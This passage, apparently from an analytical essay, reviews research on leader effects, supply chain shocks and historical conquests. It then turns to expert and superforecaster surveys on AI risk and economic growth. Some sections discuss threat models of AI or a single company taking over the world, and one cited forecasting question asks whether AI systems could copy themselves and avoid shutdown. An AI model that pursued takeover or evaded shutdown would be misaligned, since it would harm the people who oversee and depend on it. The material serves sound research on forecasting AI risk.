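Experimenters know the right answer to a problem they invent about two production lines, but nobody knows as surely how rich China would have become without Mao Zedong. This makes it hard to correct someone who blames him for too much or too little. Economists come closest to an answer with natural experiments, in which one thing about a society, such as its leader, changes by chance rather than because of how the society is doing.

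### When a national leader dies

Comparing economic growth under different leaders mixes up cause and effect, because a booming economy helps leaders win elections and avoid coups. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough data on growth. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

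Growth varies from one five-year period to the next even when the same person stays in charge, so Jones and Olken measured how much more it changed around a death. Let J be the average squared change around a death, divided by the average that chance alone would produce. Let s be the typical variation in yearly growth, about 6 percentage points, and T the number of years on each side of the death. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next, a leader who is one standard deviation better than average adds

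√((J − 1) × s² / T)

percentage points to growth each year. J was 1.312, so the effect is √(0.312 × 36 / 5), or about 1.5 points. Roughly one leader in six would be at least that much better than average, and another one in six at least that much worse. Ten years of an extra 1.5 points leave a country about 16 percent richer.

The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero, because gains in some countries offset losses in others. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year afterwards. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalized all private land, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in 1986. In many other cases, growth hardly changed.

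The effect was larger for autocrats, at about 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders, though with only 22 deaths in that group, they could have missed a small one. Among autocrats, the effect was detectable only in countries without political parties. Leaders of the poorest countries also had no detectable effect, perhaps because a weak state can't carry out its leader's plans. Rulers seem to change a country most when few people can refuse their orders and many can carry them out, so their power depends partly on other people.

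A sudden death might also disrupt a government no matter who takes over. Jones and Olken got similar results when they skipped the first year or two after the death, but Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, still considered this a weakness and tried another method that included every leader, not just those who died. They randomly shuffled the order in which a country's leaders had served, keeping each leader's years in office together. The real order fitted the growth figures better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffled orders. They also estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 points to growth.

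Berry and Fowler found no sign of leader effects in countries that had always been democracies. They point out that voters may be choosing between similarly able candidates. Replacing one president with another would then change little, even though replacing the president with a random citizen might change a lot. American governors affected state revenue and property crime but had no detectable effect on income or employment. Mayors of large cities had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including crime.

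Even though leaders matter, it is hard for a voter to tell which ones do. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effects of 650 leaders and could distinguish only about 45 of them from zero. In their simulations, luck moves a country's growth by about 5 percentage points in a typical year. Over a five-year term, it moves average growth by 5/√5, or 2.2 points, which is more than the 1.5-point difference between a good leader and an average one. Assuming that every leader has no effect gives more accurate estimates than judging leaders by their country's growth. The best method credits a leader with about a sixth of the difference between actual and expected growth, so a leader whose country grows 3 points faster than expected gets credit for half a point.

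Someone who judges leaders by growth alone will therefore usually exaggerate the difference between them, much as participants in the weak-link game did when they judged a speaker by the group's score. A leader's effect can also come from other people's reactions. Raoul Cédras, the general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president, had the most significant negative effect on growth that Easterly and Pennings found, largely because foreign governments responded with sanctions that badly damaged the economy.

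### Chief executives and chance

Researchers can study far more leaders of companies than of countries, but they disagree more about how much company leaders matter. In the usual method, described by Quigley and Graffin (2017) in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, researchers first estimate how much of the variation in companies' profits is explained by the year, the industry and the company. They then attribute any remaining difference between one chief executive's term and the next to the executives. Most estimates of the executives' share of the variation are near 15 percent.

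In 2014, Markus Fitza used this method on American companies and got 17.7 percent. He then replaced the profits with random numbers, which the executives could not have influenced, and still got 13.3 percent. Fitza concluded that researchers could clearly distinguish only about 4 or 5 percent from chance.

The method attributes some noise to chief executives because a few random numbers rarely average to zero. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 20,348 yearly results from 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. After the method calculates an average for each company, it can fit another 2,228 averages to individual executives. With random data, each of these accounts for about 1/20,348 of the variation, so together they account for about 10.9 percent. Quigley and Graffin got 11 percent when they ran the method on random data.

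They argued that Fitza should have used a standard correction for the number of averages. With that correction, the executives' share was 13 percent for the real profits and zero for the random ones. A different method, designed for executives grouped within companies and companies within industries, gave 22 percent for the real profits and 0.1 percent for the random ones. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that more advanced methods don't avoid the problem, and that most of the effect is still due to chance under more realistic assumptions about luck.

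Real luck often comes in streaks, unlike Fitza's original random numbers. A company with a popular product may do well for five years, and whoever is in charge will look talented. Berry and Fowler allowed for streaks by shuffling the order of executives while leaving the companies' results unchanged. They studied nearly 600 large American companies on nine measures, such as profitability, investment and debt. Executives had a statistically significant effect on only one, the amount of cash the company held. The same test easily detected the effects of coaches in professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey, so it can find leader effects when they are large.

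Yet a company can do much worse without its chief executive. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) found that chief executives' stays in hospital affected profitability and investment, especially in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that rely on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The data came from nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish companies, according to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches.

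These findings are compatible with Berry and Fowler's, because a company can need a leader and still perform equally well under any qualified one. Small Danish companies may also depend more on one person than large American ones with many layers of management. For predicting how fast a particular company will change an industry, the difference between its founder and the next-best candidate matters more than what would happen with nobody in charge. Berry and Fowler's results suggest that this difference is small for most large companies, but they can't rule out a few exceptional founders.

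### Star scientists and rival inventors

A famous scientist can influence what others in the field work on without having authority over them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61. It compared 3,076 small research fields that had lost one of these scientists with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. It left out the eminent scientists' own papers, so that a field wouldn't appear to shrink simply because one of them had stopped publishing.

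After a star scientist died, former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written about 11 percent of the papers, so the two changes together imply that the field's total output rose by roughly 5 percent, which isn't clearly distinguishable from no change. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited.

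The field seems to have depended heavily on its star if we look only at the collaborators, but the total number of papers suggests that it hardly did. The star mainly affected who worked in the field and what direction their work took. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that stars used their control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the stars. The researchers warn against applying the result to sciences organized differently, such as particle physics, where one experiment may need thousands of people. A company that owns its field's expensive equipment might be much harder to replace than a biologist.

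Henrich's claim that several people often invent the same thing has a long history in sociology. In 1961, Robert Merton reported on 264 discoveries that two or more scientists had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) makes a similar case for technology. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Thomas Edison found a bamboo fiber that made a better filament for the light bulb, which others had already developed. Lemley concludes that almost all significant new technologies were invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working separately.

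A list of shared discoveries can't show how often a missing inventor would have made a difference, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. About 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, 368 will have one, and 368 will have none. If one person stays at home, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody else takes the apple they would have picked. There can therefore be many shared discoveries even if many others depended on one person.

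Inventors can see which problems are ready to solve, and many work on the same ones, which makes each inventor easier to replace. Merton thought a genius could do the work of many lesser scientists. He examined about 400 papers and speeches by the physicist Lord Kelvin and found 32 discoveries that a total of 30 other people had also made independently. Without Kelvin, all 32 would probably still have been made, but by many different people and in some cases later.

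Even an inventor whom others could easily have replaced may gain lasting power by finishing first. Bell got the telephone patent, and his company dominated American telephones until the patent expired in the 1890s. His win greatly affected who controlled telephones, even though it hardly changed when people got them. Similarly, a company that won a close race to develop AI could end up with more power than its rivals, even if they would soon have developed the same technology.

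### When a distant supplier fails

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck northeastern Japan. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, used records of which Japanese companies bought from which others to trace how the economic damage spread. Companies outside the disaster area whose suppliers had been hit grew roughly 3 to 4 percentage points less than they would have otherwise. Growth also slowed at companies whose customers had been hit, and at the suppliers and customers of these companies.

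The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster reduced the country's growth over the following year by 0.47 percentage points, a loss equal to about a tenth of what those prefectures produced. Effects tended to be smaller for companies further along the supply chain, as White's participants would have expected. But there are many more of these companies, so small effects on each can add up to a large loss.

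Christoph Boehm and colleagues studied the same earthquake's effects in the United States. American factories owned by Japanese companies cut their output almost in proportion to the drop in parts they received. Over a few months, the elasticity of substitution between those parts and other inputs was close to zero, meaning the factories could barely replace them. The companies could probably have found or built other sources within a few years, so a ten-year forecast based on the spring of 2011 would exaggerate how much they depended on one supplier.

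How hard the missing part is to replace also matters. Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat (2016) studied American companies whose suppliers were hit by hurricanes, blizzards and other disasters. For each dollar of sales a supplier lost, its customers lost $2.40. The losses were especially large when the supplier made something that customers couldn't easily buy elsewhere. They also spread to the customers' other suppliers, whose parts the customers couldn't use until the missing one arrived.

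This evidence supports Hanson's view that groups depend on distant strangers. It also fits Charles Jones's warning about weak links, since an attacker who disabled one plant might stop factories on another continent.

### A quarter of the group

A small group can also change a society by persuading others to follow it. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large such a group has to be. They recruited 194 people and divided them into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each member suggested a name for it, earning money if the two names matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

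The researchers then added people who secretly worked for them and always used a new name. The five groups where these people made up less than 25 percent of members kept the old name. In the five where they made up 25 percent or more, between 72 and 100 percent of the group adopted the new one. In a group of 24, adding one such person is enough to raise their share from 21 to 25 percent.

A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why one more person can matter so much. Suppose each member remembers the last twelve meetings and uses whichever name came up more often. If 20 percent of the group always use the new name and the rest still use the old one, the chance that a member has heard the new name in at least seven of those meetings is 0.4 percent. At 25 percent, the chance is 1.4 percent, more than three times as high. Each member who switches makes the new name more common,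 so others become more likely to switch. Once 35 percent are using it, the chance is about 8 percent, and the change soon sustains itself.

The 25 percent threshold depends on the circumstances. In the model, it is higher when people remember more meetings, because they are harder to convert. Conditions in the experiment also favored change, since nobody cared which name won, the old convention was only minutes old, and the committed members never gave up or disagreed with each other. A company trying to replace an established technology would face customers who had paid for the old one and competitors equally committed to keeping it.

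A quarter of a large society is also a large group. In the United States it would be more than 80 million people, and someone would first have to recruit them. But people can easily misjudge how much a minority can achieve near a threshold. An observer who had seen committed minorities of 15 and 20 percent achieve almost nothing might expect 25 percent to achieve little more. After seeing 25 percent succeed, the observer might credit the last person to join with changing the whole population, although that person would have failed without the others.

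### Cortés and Pizarro

One of the strongest historical cases for rapid takeover is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, which argues that a group with only a moderate advantage in technology and experience might take over a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later, he had captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, which may have had 200,000 inhabitants. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, and his followers occupied the Inca capital a year later.

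Historians such as Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), reply that the Spaniards were a small part of the forces that won. Cortés lost hundreds of men retreating from Tenochtitlan in 1520. When he returned, tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs fought beside him. By then, smallpox had killed many of the city's defenders, including the emperor. Pizarro arrived as Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother, whose supporters were willing to help the Spaniards. Even so, the last independent Inca state held out until 1572.

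The Spanish conquests still challenge Hanson's argument, even though local allies and disease explain how so few Spaniards could win. The Tlaxcalans did much of the fighting, and the Spanish crown ended up ruling them too. A group can depend completely on its allies during a conquest and still dominate them afterwards, if the allies don't foresee this or can't agree to prevent it. Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third example, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years, without the help of an epidemic. However, the Portuguese mostly controlled harbors and sea trade, not the large states inland.

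The famous conquests are also a biased sample. To estimate how often small groups conquer large societies, a historian would have to count failed expeditions too. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida to conquer it, and four of them reached Mexico alive. His men had the same kind of weapons as Cortés's men in Mexico, but they found no rich empire to capture and no large army of allies.

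Ignoring a small group's allies makes people underestimate the group before it succeeds and overestimate it afterward. An Aztec official in 1519 who counted 500 foreigners and ignored the possibility that Tlaxcala would join them would have seen little danger. A modern reader who ignores Tlaxcala will think that 500 people can defeat an empire on their own, which is the mistake Hanson described.

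### Imagining that history went differently

*When do past events require explanation?* (Bruckmüller, Hegarty and colleagues, 2017) reviews research on how people without training in history explain the past. People find it easier to imagine a person acting differently than background conditions being different. They also focus on explaining the later of two events. For example, when researchers told people how many Norwegians emigrated to the United States in 1870 and in 1880, people mostly tried to explain the 1880 figure, although the 1870 figure needed explaining just as much. These habits could make it tempting to conclude that Mexico's future depended on Cortés surviving the retreat of 1520, when he could easily have died. They could also make a leader's last decision seem more important than the alliances that made it possible.

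Experts have trouble with such questions too. Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked specialists in world politics about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. For different days of the crisis, the experts estimated how likely it was to end peacefully and how likely it was to end in some kind of violence. These two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, and the experts' estimates added up to only slightly more.

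The experts also judged the probability of six more specific kinds of violent ending, which differed, for example, in whether the fighting stayed local and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. Together, these six covered the same possibilities as the single question about violence, but the experts' six answers plus their probability of peace added up to well over 100 percent. Tetlock and Lebow found the same pattern when they asked historians about ways the West might not have come to dominate the world.

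Nobody knows how likely war was in October 1962, but estimates that add up to more than 100 percent must be wrong. Suppose an expert gives peace a 75 percent chance and violence 25 percent. Asked separately about six kinds of violence, the expert finds each one conceivable and gives it 10 percent. The estimates for violence now add up to 60 percent, and adding the 75 percent for peace makes 135 percent, although the expert has learned nothing new about the crisis.

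Psychologists call this splitting of a possibility into details "unpacking". It most affected experts who were comfortable with ambiguity and willing to consider several theories. In Tetlock's other research, such experts made better forecasts than those who relied on one big idea. Experts who preferred simple explanations were less swayed by the detailed scenarios, but they also tended to dismiss any suggestion that history had nearly contradicted their theories. For instance, someone who believed that nuclear weapons prevent war would find it hard to imagine the crisis ending in war.

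Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that unpacking a category into its parts can make people's estimates more accurate or less accurate. Stanford students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58 percent of deaths in the United States. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 percent, closer to the true figure of about 92 percent. For unnatural causes, such as accidents and murder, unpacking raised the total from 32 to 53 percent, much further from the true figure of about 8 percent.

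Someone who has read several detailed stories about one company taking over the world may judge each of them possible and come to think that some takeover is likely, while "no single group takes over" remains one vague alternative. The reader could correct for this by describing the alternatives in equal detail. Rivals might copy the company's technology, a supplier might refuse to serve it, its allies might turn against it, or a government might shut it down. The probabilities of all these futures, including the takeovers, then have to add up to 100 percent. Readers who had never considered how a takeover could happen might think one more likely after this exercise, while those who had read only takeover stories would probably think one less likely.

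## Forecasting panels on AI and the sources of disagreement

People who have studied AI for years still disagree about how much of the world one system or company could change, and how soon. They could agree about how capable an advanced AI will become and still disagree about its effects on everyone else, if they differ mainly in how self-sufficient they imagine it to be. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, has asked several panels for probabilities and written reasons, which give some idea of where the disagreement starts.

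### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them spend eight weeks in April and May 2023 trying to work out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the study, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The other two skeptics and all eleven people in the "concerned" group were experts in the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Because participants were selected this way, the gap between the groups doesn't show how far experts and superforecasters differ in general.

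At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilization) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The median skeptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, but many of those who changed their forecasts said the other side's arguments weren't the reason.

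Misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement, since both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. However, a reader of the institute's account noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned view left out that group's first point, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The skeptics distrusted arguments with many steps.

Bar-Hillel found that people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, and either side could be making this error. The concerned group may be too confident in a long chain of reasoning, or the skeptics may be too confident that every safeguard will hold.

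The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. As an invented example, suppose a skeptic thinks this finding has a 5 percent chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 2 percent if it happened. A concerned participant gives it a 50 percent chance, and would move from 20 to 24 percent if it happened and to 16 percent if it didn't. The finding would widen the gap between them to 22 percentage points, while its absence would narrow the gap to about 16. In the real project, one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Questions about AI's near-term effects on the economy didn't seem to be strong cruxes either.

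The groups agreed much more about what AI will eventually be able to do. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The typical skeptic seems to expect people to stay in charge for centuries after AI surpasses them at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

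Some skeptics said that an AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a "long tail" of tasks would continue to require humans. Both are claims about dependence. By the bottleneck formula, if people still did 5 percent of the work at their old speed, the whole could become at most 20 times faster. At that limit, four centuries of change would take 20 years. Skeptics who expect AI to take centuries must therefore think people will keep a larger share of the work, or expect something else to slow it, such as resistance from governments. The two groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to danger and how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The second disagreement has little to do with interdependence.

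The groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or well-being. The median skeptic then gave a 30 percent chance of a bad outcome from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. The skeptics also saw a substantial risk from AI, but they thought most of it lay further in the future.

These dates seem to reflect different views of history. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents. That comparison leaves out an AI's need for people to make its chips and supply its electricity, at least until machines can do this, whereas hunters didn't need living mammoths to make their spears. A concerned participant who overlooked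 this dependence would be making the mistake Hanson described, but one who expected machines to take over the chip factories would not.

The skeptics' assumption can also be read in two ways. They may have been allowing for interdependence without saying so, if the world has changed slowly because people had to wait for one another. Or they may simply have expected the future to resemble the past. Another reader of the study observed that no supply chain has ever been automated enough to become self-sufficient. This helps explain why nothing like a machine takeover has happened before, but it doesn't show how long the obstacle will last.

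### Faster research and what follows from it

The argument for a local takeoff has at least two steps: AI speeds up AI research, and the faster research then changes the rest of the world. Someone can accept the first step without the second. In August 2025, METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published a small pilot survey in which it and the institute asked about each step separately. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and 10 superforecasters.

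For the first step, participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that "effective compute", which combines computing power with software efficiency, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and its software needs only half as much to perform equally well, effective compute has quadrupled. If effective compute had grown fourfold every year, for instance, it would have grown about 4,100-fold in six years. Matching that in two years would require 64-fold growth each year.

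The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. METR then asked them to suppose that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent, nearly closing the gap. Supposing that AI scored well on tasks lasting a day made little difference, since many participants already expected this by 2027. Some disagreement returned under a stronger supposition, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The participating experts then thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

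Both groups doubted that growth in physical computing power would speed up much. They thought rapid acceleration was most likely to come from "post-training", the work of improving a model after its main training run. Even participants who expected faster progress seem to have recognized that a company can improve its software sooner than it can get more chips.

For the second step, participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The median expert gave each event a chance of more than 18 percent, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5 percent. When participants supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between the estimates stayed about the same. If both tripled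 their estimates, for example, a superforecaster would go from 0.4 to 1.2 percent and an expert from 18 to 54 percent.

As in the 2023 project, people who nearly agreed about what AI could do disagreed widely about its consequences. The superforecasters' reasons included physical and technical barriers, and they expected people to intervene. But the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could by then match people at almost any mental work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), while the superforecasters were split on this. So some of the gap in the second step may come from different ideas of how capable the AI would be.

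Someone who pays attention to interdependence should also treat the four events differently. There is strong reason to doubt that the world could double its energy consumption in a year, because that would require an enormous number of new power plants and people to build them. A disaster might need only one failure in something everybody relies on, and Jones argued that such weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner. Yet the median superforecaster thought both kinds of event very unlikely. Superforecasters may have trusted people to contain a disaster, or they may give low probabilities to extreme events in general, whatever the events depend on.

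These results come from 18 people, whose answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. With only 8 experts, one or two different recruits could have changed a median considerably.

### What economists disagree about

A larger survey better shows how much each part of the disagreement matters. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who worked on AI at companies or policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The 121 economists and AI experts came from nearly 4,900 people the researchers contacted, so those with a strong interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

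Participants read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the "moderate" one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the "rapid" one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent.

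The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2020s, or 3.3 percent if AI progressed rapidly. For the late 2040s, the forecasts under rapid progress were 3.5 percent among economists, 4 percent among superforecasters, 4.5 percent among the public and 5.3 percent among AI experts. All of these are far below the 30 percent a year that some writers consider possible.

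In 2025, Cunningham argued that disagreements about AI's economic effects are mostly about how fast AI will improve rather than the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by pooling all the economists' forecasts, including each person's uncertainty, and calculating how much of the total variance, or spread, came from each of four sources.

Suppose two forecasters, Maria and Leo, both expect growth of 2 percent without rapid progress in AI. In any scenario, both think growth could easily be a percentage point higher or lower (a standard deviation of 1). In the first case, they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Both expect it to bring 4 percent growth, but Maria gives it a 10 percent chance and Leo gives it 30 percent. Maria's average forecast is then 2.2 percent and Leo's is 2.6 percent. Each is 0.2 away from the midpoint, so this disagreement adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the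 variance.

In the second example, Maria and Leo disagree only about the economy. Both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance, but Maria expects it to bring 3 percent growth and Leo expects 5 percent. Each forecast is 1 percentage point from the midpoint of 4 percent. Weighted by the scenario's 20 percent chance, the disagreement contributes 0.2 × 1², or 0.2. The table compares both examples with the results from the economists' forecasts for 2030.

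| Source of the spread | Maria and Leo disagree about AI | Maria and Leo disagree about the economy | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 61% | 54% | 79% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 37% | 35% | 5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 2% | 0% | 0.3% |

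Most of the spread came from economists being unsure of their own forecasts. Their disagreement with each other was nearly all about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for employment, unemployment, household income and inequality, and concluded that Cunningham was wrong about their participants.

The economists disagreed about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. This hardly affected the spread of their growth forecasts because they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. The disagreement's contribution to the variance of the forecasts is the square of the added growth times the variance of the probabilities. If the added growth is 1 point and the probabilities for rapid progress have a standard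 deviation of about 0.1, the contribution is 1² × 0.1², or 0.01. That is roughly half a percent of the total variance of about 2.2, close to the reported figure. If everyone had expected rapid progress to add 10 points, the same disagreement would have contributed a hundred times as much. Cunningham could therefore still be right about people who expect AI to transform the economy, few of whom seem to have taken part.

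The 16 percent also includes disagreement about things other than highly capable AI. About two thirds of it came from the slow and moderate scenarios, in which economists might disagree as much about trade wars or an aging population as about AI. People who chose the same scenario may also have pictured different AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because most of those who departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming that software would improve faster than robots.

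In their written reasons, the economists mentioned both halves of interdependence. Most often, they explained their modest forecasts by the slow and uneven spread of new technology, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centers. However, the researchers had told all participants to remember that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, we can't tell whether people forget these obstacles until somebody mentions them, and so forecast much faster growth. The forecast entry screen also prominently displayed past growth, which may have kept participants' answers close to it.

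### Monthly surveys of experts and the public

The institute also runs a three-year panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its members include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology, and they answer a new set of questions every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, it wrote questions for the fourth wave about AI's effect on AI research because some experts expect improvements in AI research to cause an explosion in what AI can do.

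Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together on how important AI will be. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists predicted where AI would stand by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares these predictions with the same people's from nine months earlier. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

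The two groups also gave similar dates. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts expected it in 2050 and the superforecasters in 2047. The superforecasters predicted that in 2028 AI would complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts predicted 2030 and the public 2037.

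The panel suggests that superforecasters aren't generally slower than experts to expect powerful AI. It doesn't show that the dispute of 2023 has ended, because Rosenberg and colleagues had picked people who disagreed and had asked them about extinction. The public expects powerful AI latest, which fits the hypothesis that most people assume the future will look like the present. But members of the public weren't simply indifferent, as only 42 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters.

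Later waves included more direct questions about consequences. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Both groups considered how other people would react, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws in time.

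Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Some who expected such a restriction to come late thought companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action. A forecaster predicting how far one company could get therefore has to guess whether the company's caution will make governments less likely to stop it.

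The newest wave, the tenth, ran in June and July 2026 and included a question about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would be the main reason for a fall in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. A company that designed a perfect malaria drug would still need clinics to hand it out. Others thought AI could reduce deaths by making poor regions richer, which would also improve their clinics. Superforecasters and the public expected a similar pattern, but with smaller differences between slow and rapid progress.

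Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized how the institute reported one of the panel's early results. The institute had asked participants what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described the state of AI. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, and the institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The readers objected that the share of panelists expected to choose rapid progress is different from the probability that it happens. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 23 percent, because they expect that share of panelists to call it rapid. Someone else might give the same answer because they think there is a 23 percent chance that every panelist will call it rapid and a 77 percent chance that none will.

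The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose rapid progress. The error affects how to read that question but not the questions about AGI or catastrophe, for which participants gave probabilities.

In February 2026, the panel also answered a shorter version of the survey of economic effects. Its economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent, twice the median in the original survey. The difference in timing might explain this, since most of the original answers could have come months earlier. But the panel's economists expected almost the same growth by 2030 if the scenario came true, 3.0 percent compared with 3.3 percent in the original survey.

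### Agreement about ability, disagreement about effects

In these studies, disagreement about what AI will be able to do accounts for less of the difference between people's forecasts than disagreement about what will follow. Hanson's claim would lead us to expect this if some forecasters picture an AI that needs nobody. But the same pattern would appear if the skeptics exaggerated how much an AI needs from others, or if nobody neglected anything. For example, two forecasters might both know that an AI depends on chip factories, but one might think machines could run the factories within five years while the other thinks it would take fifty.

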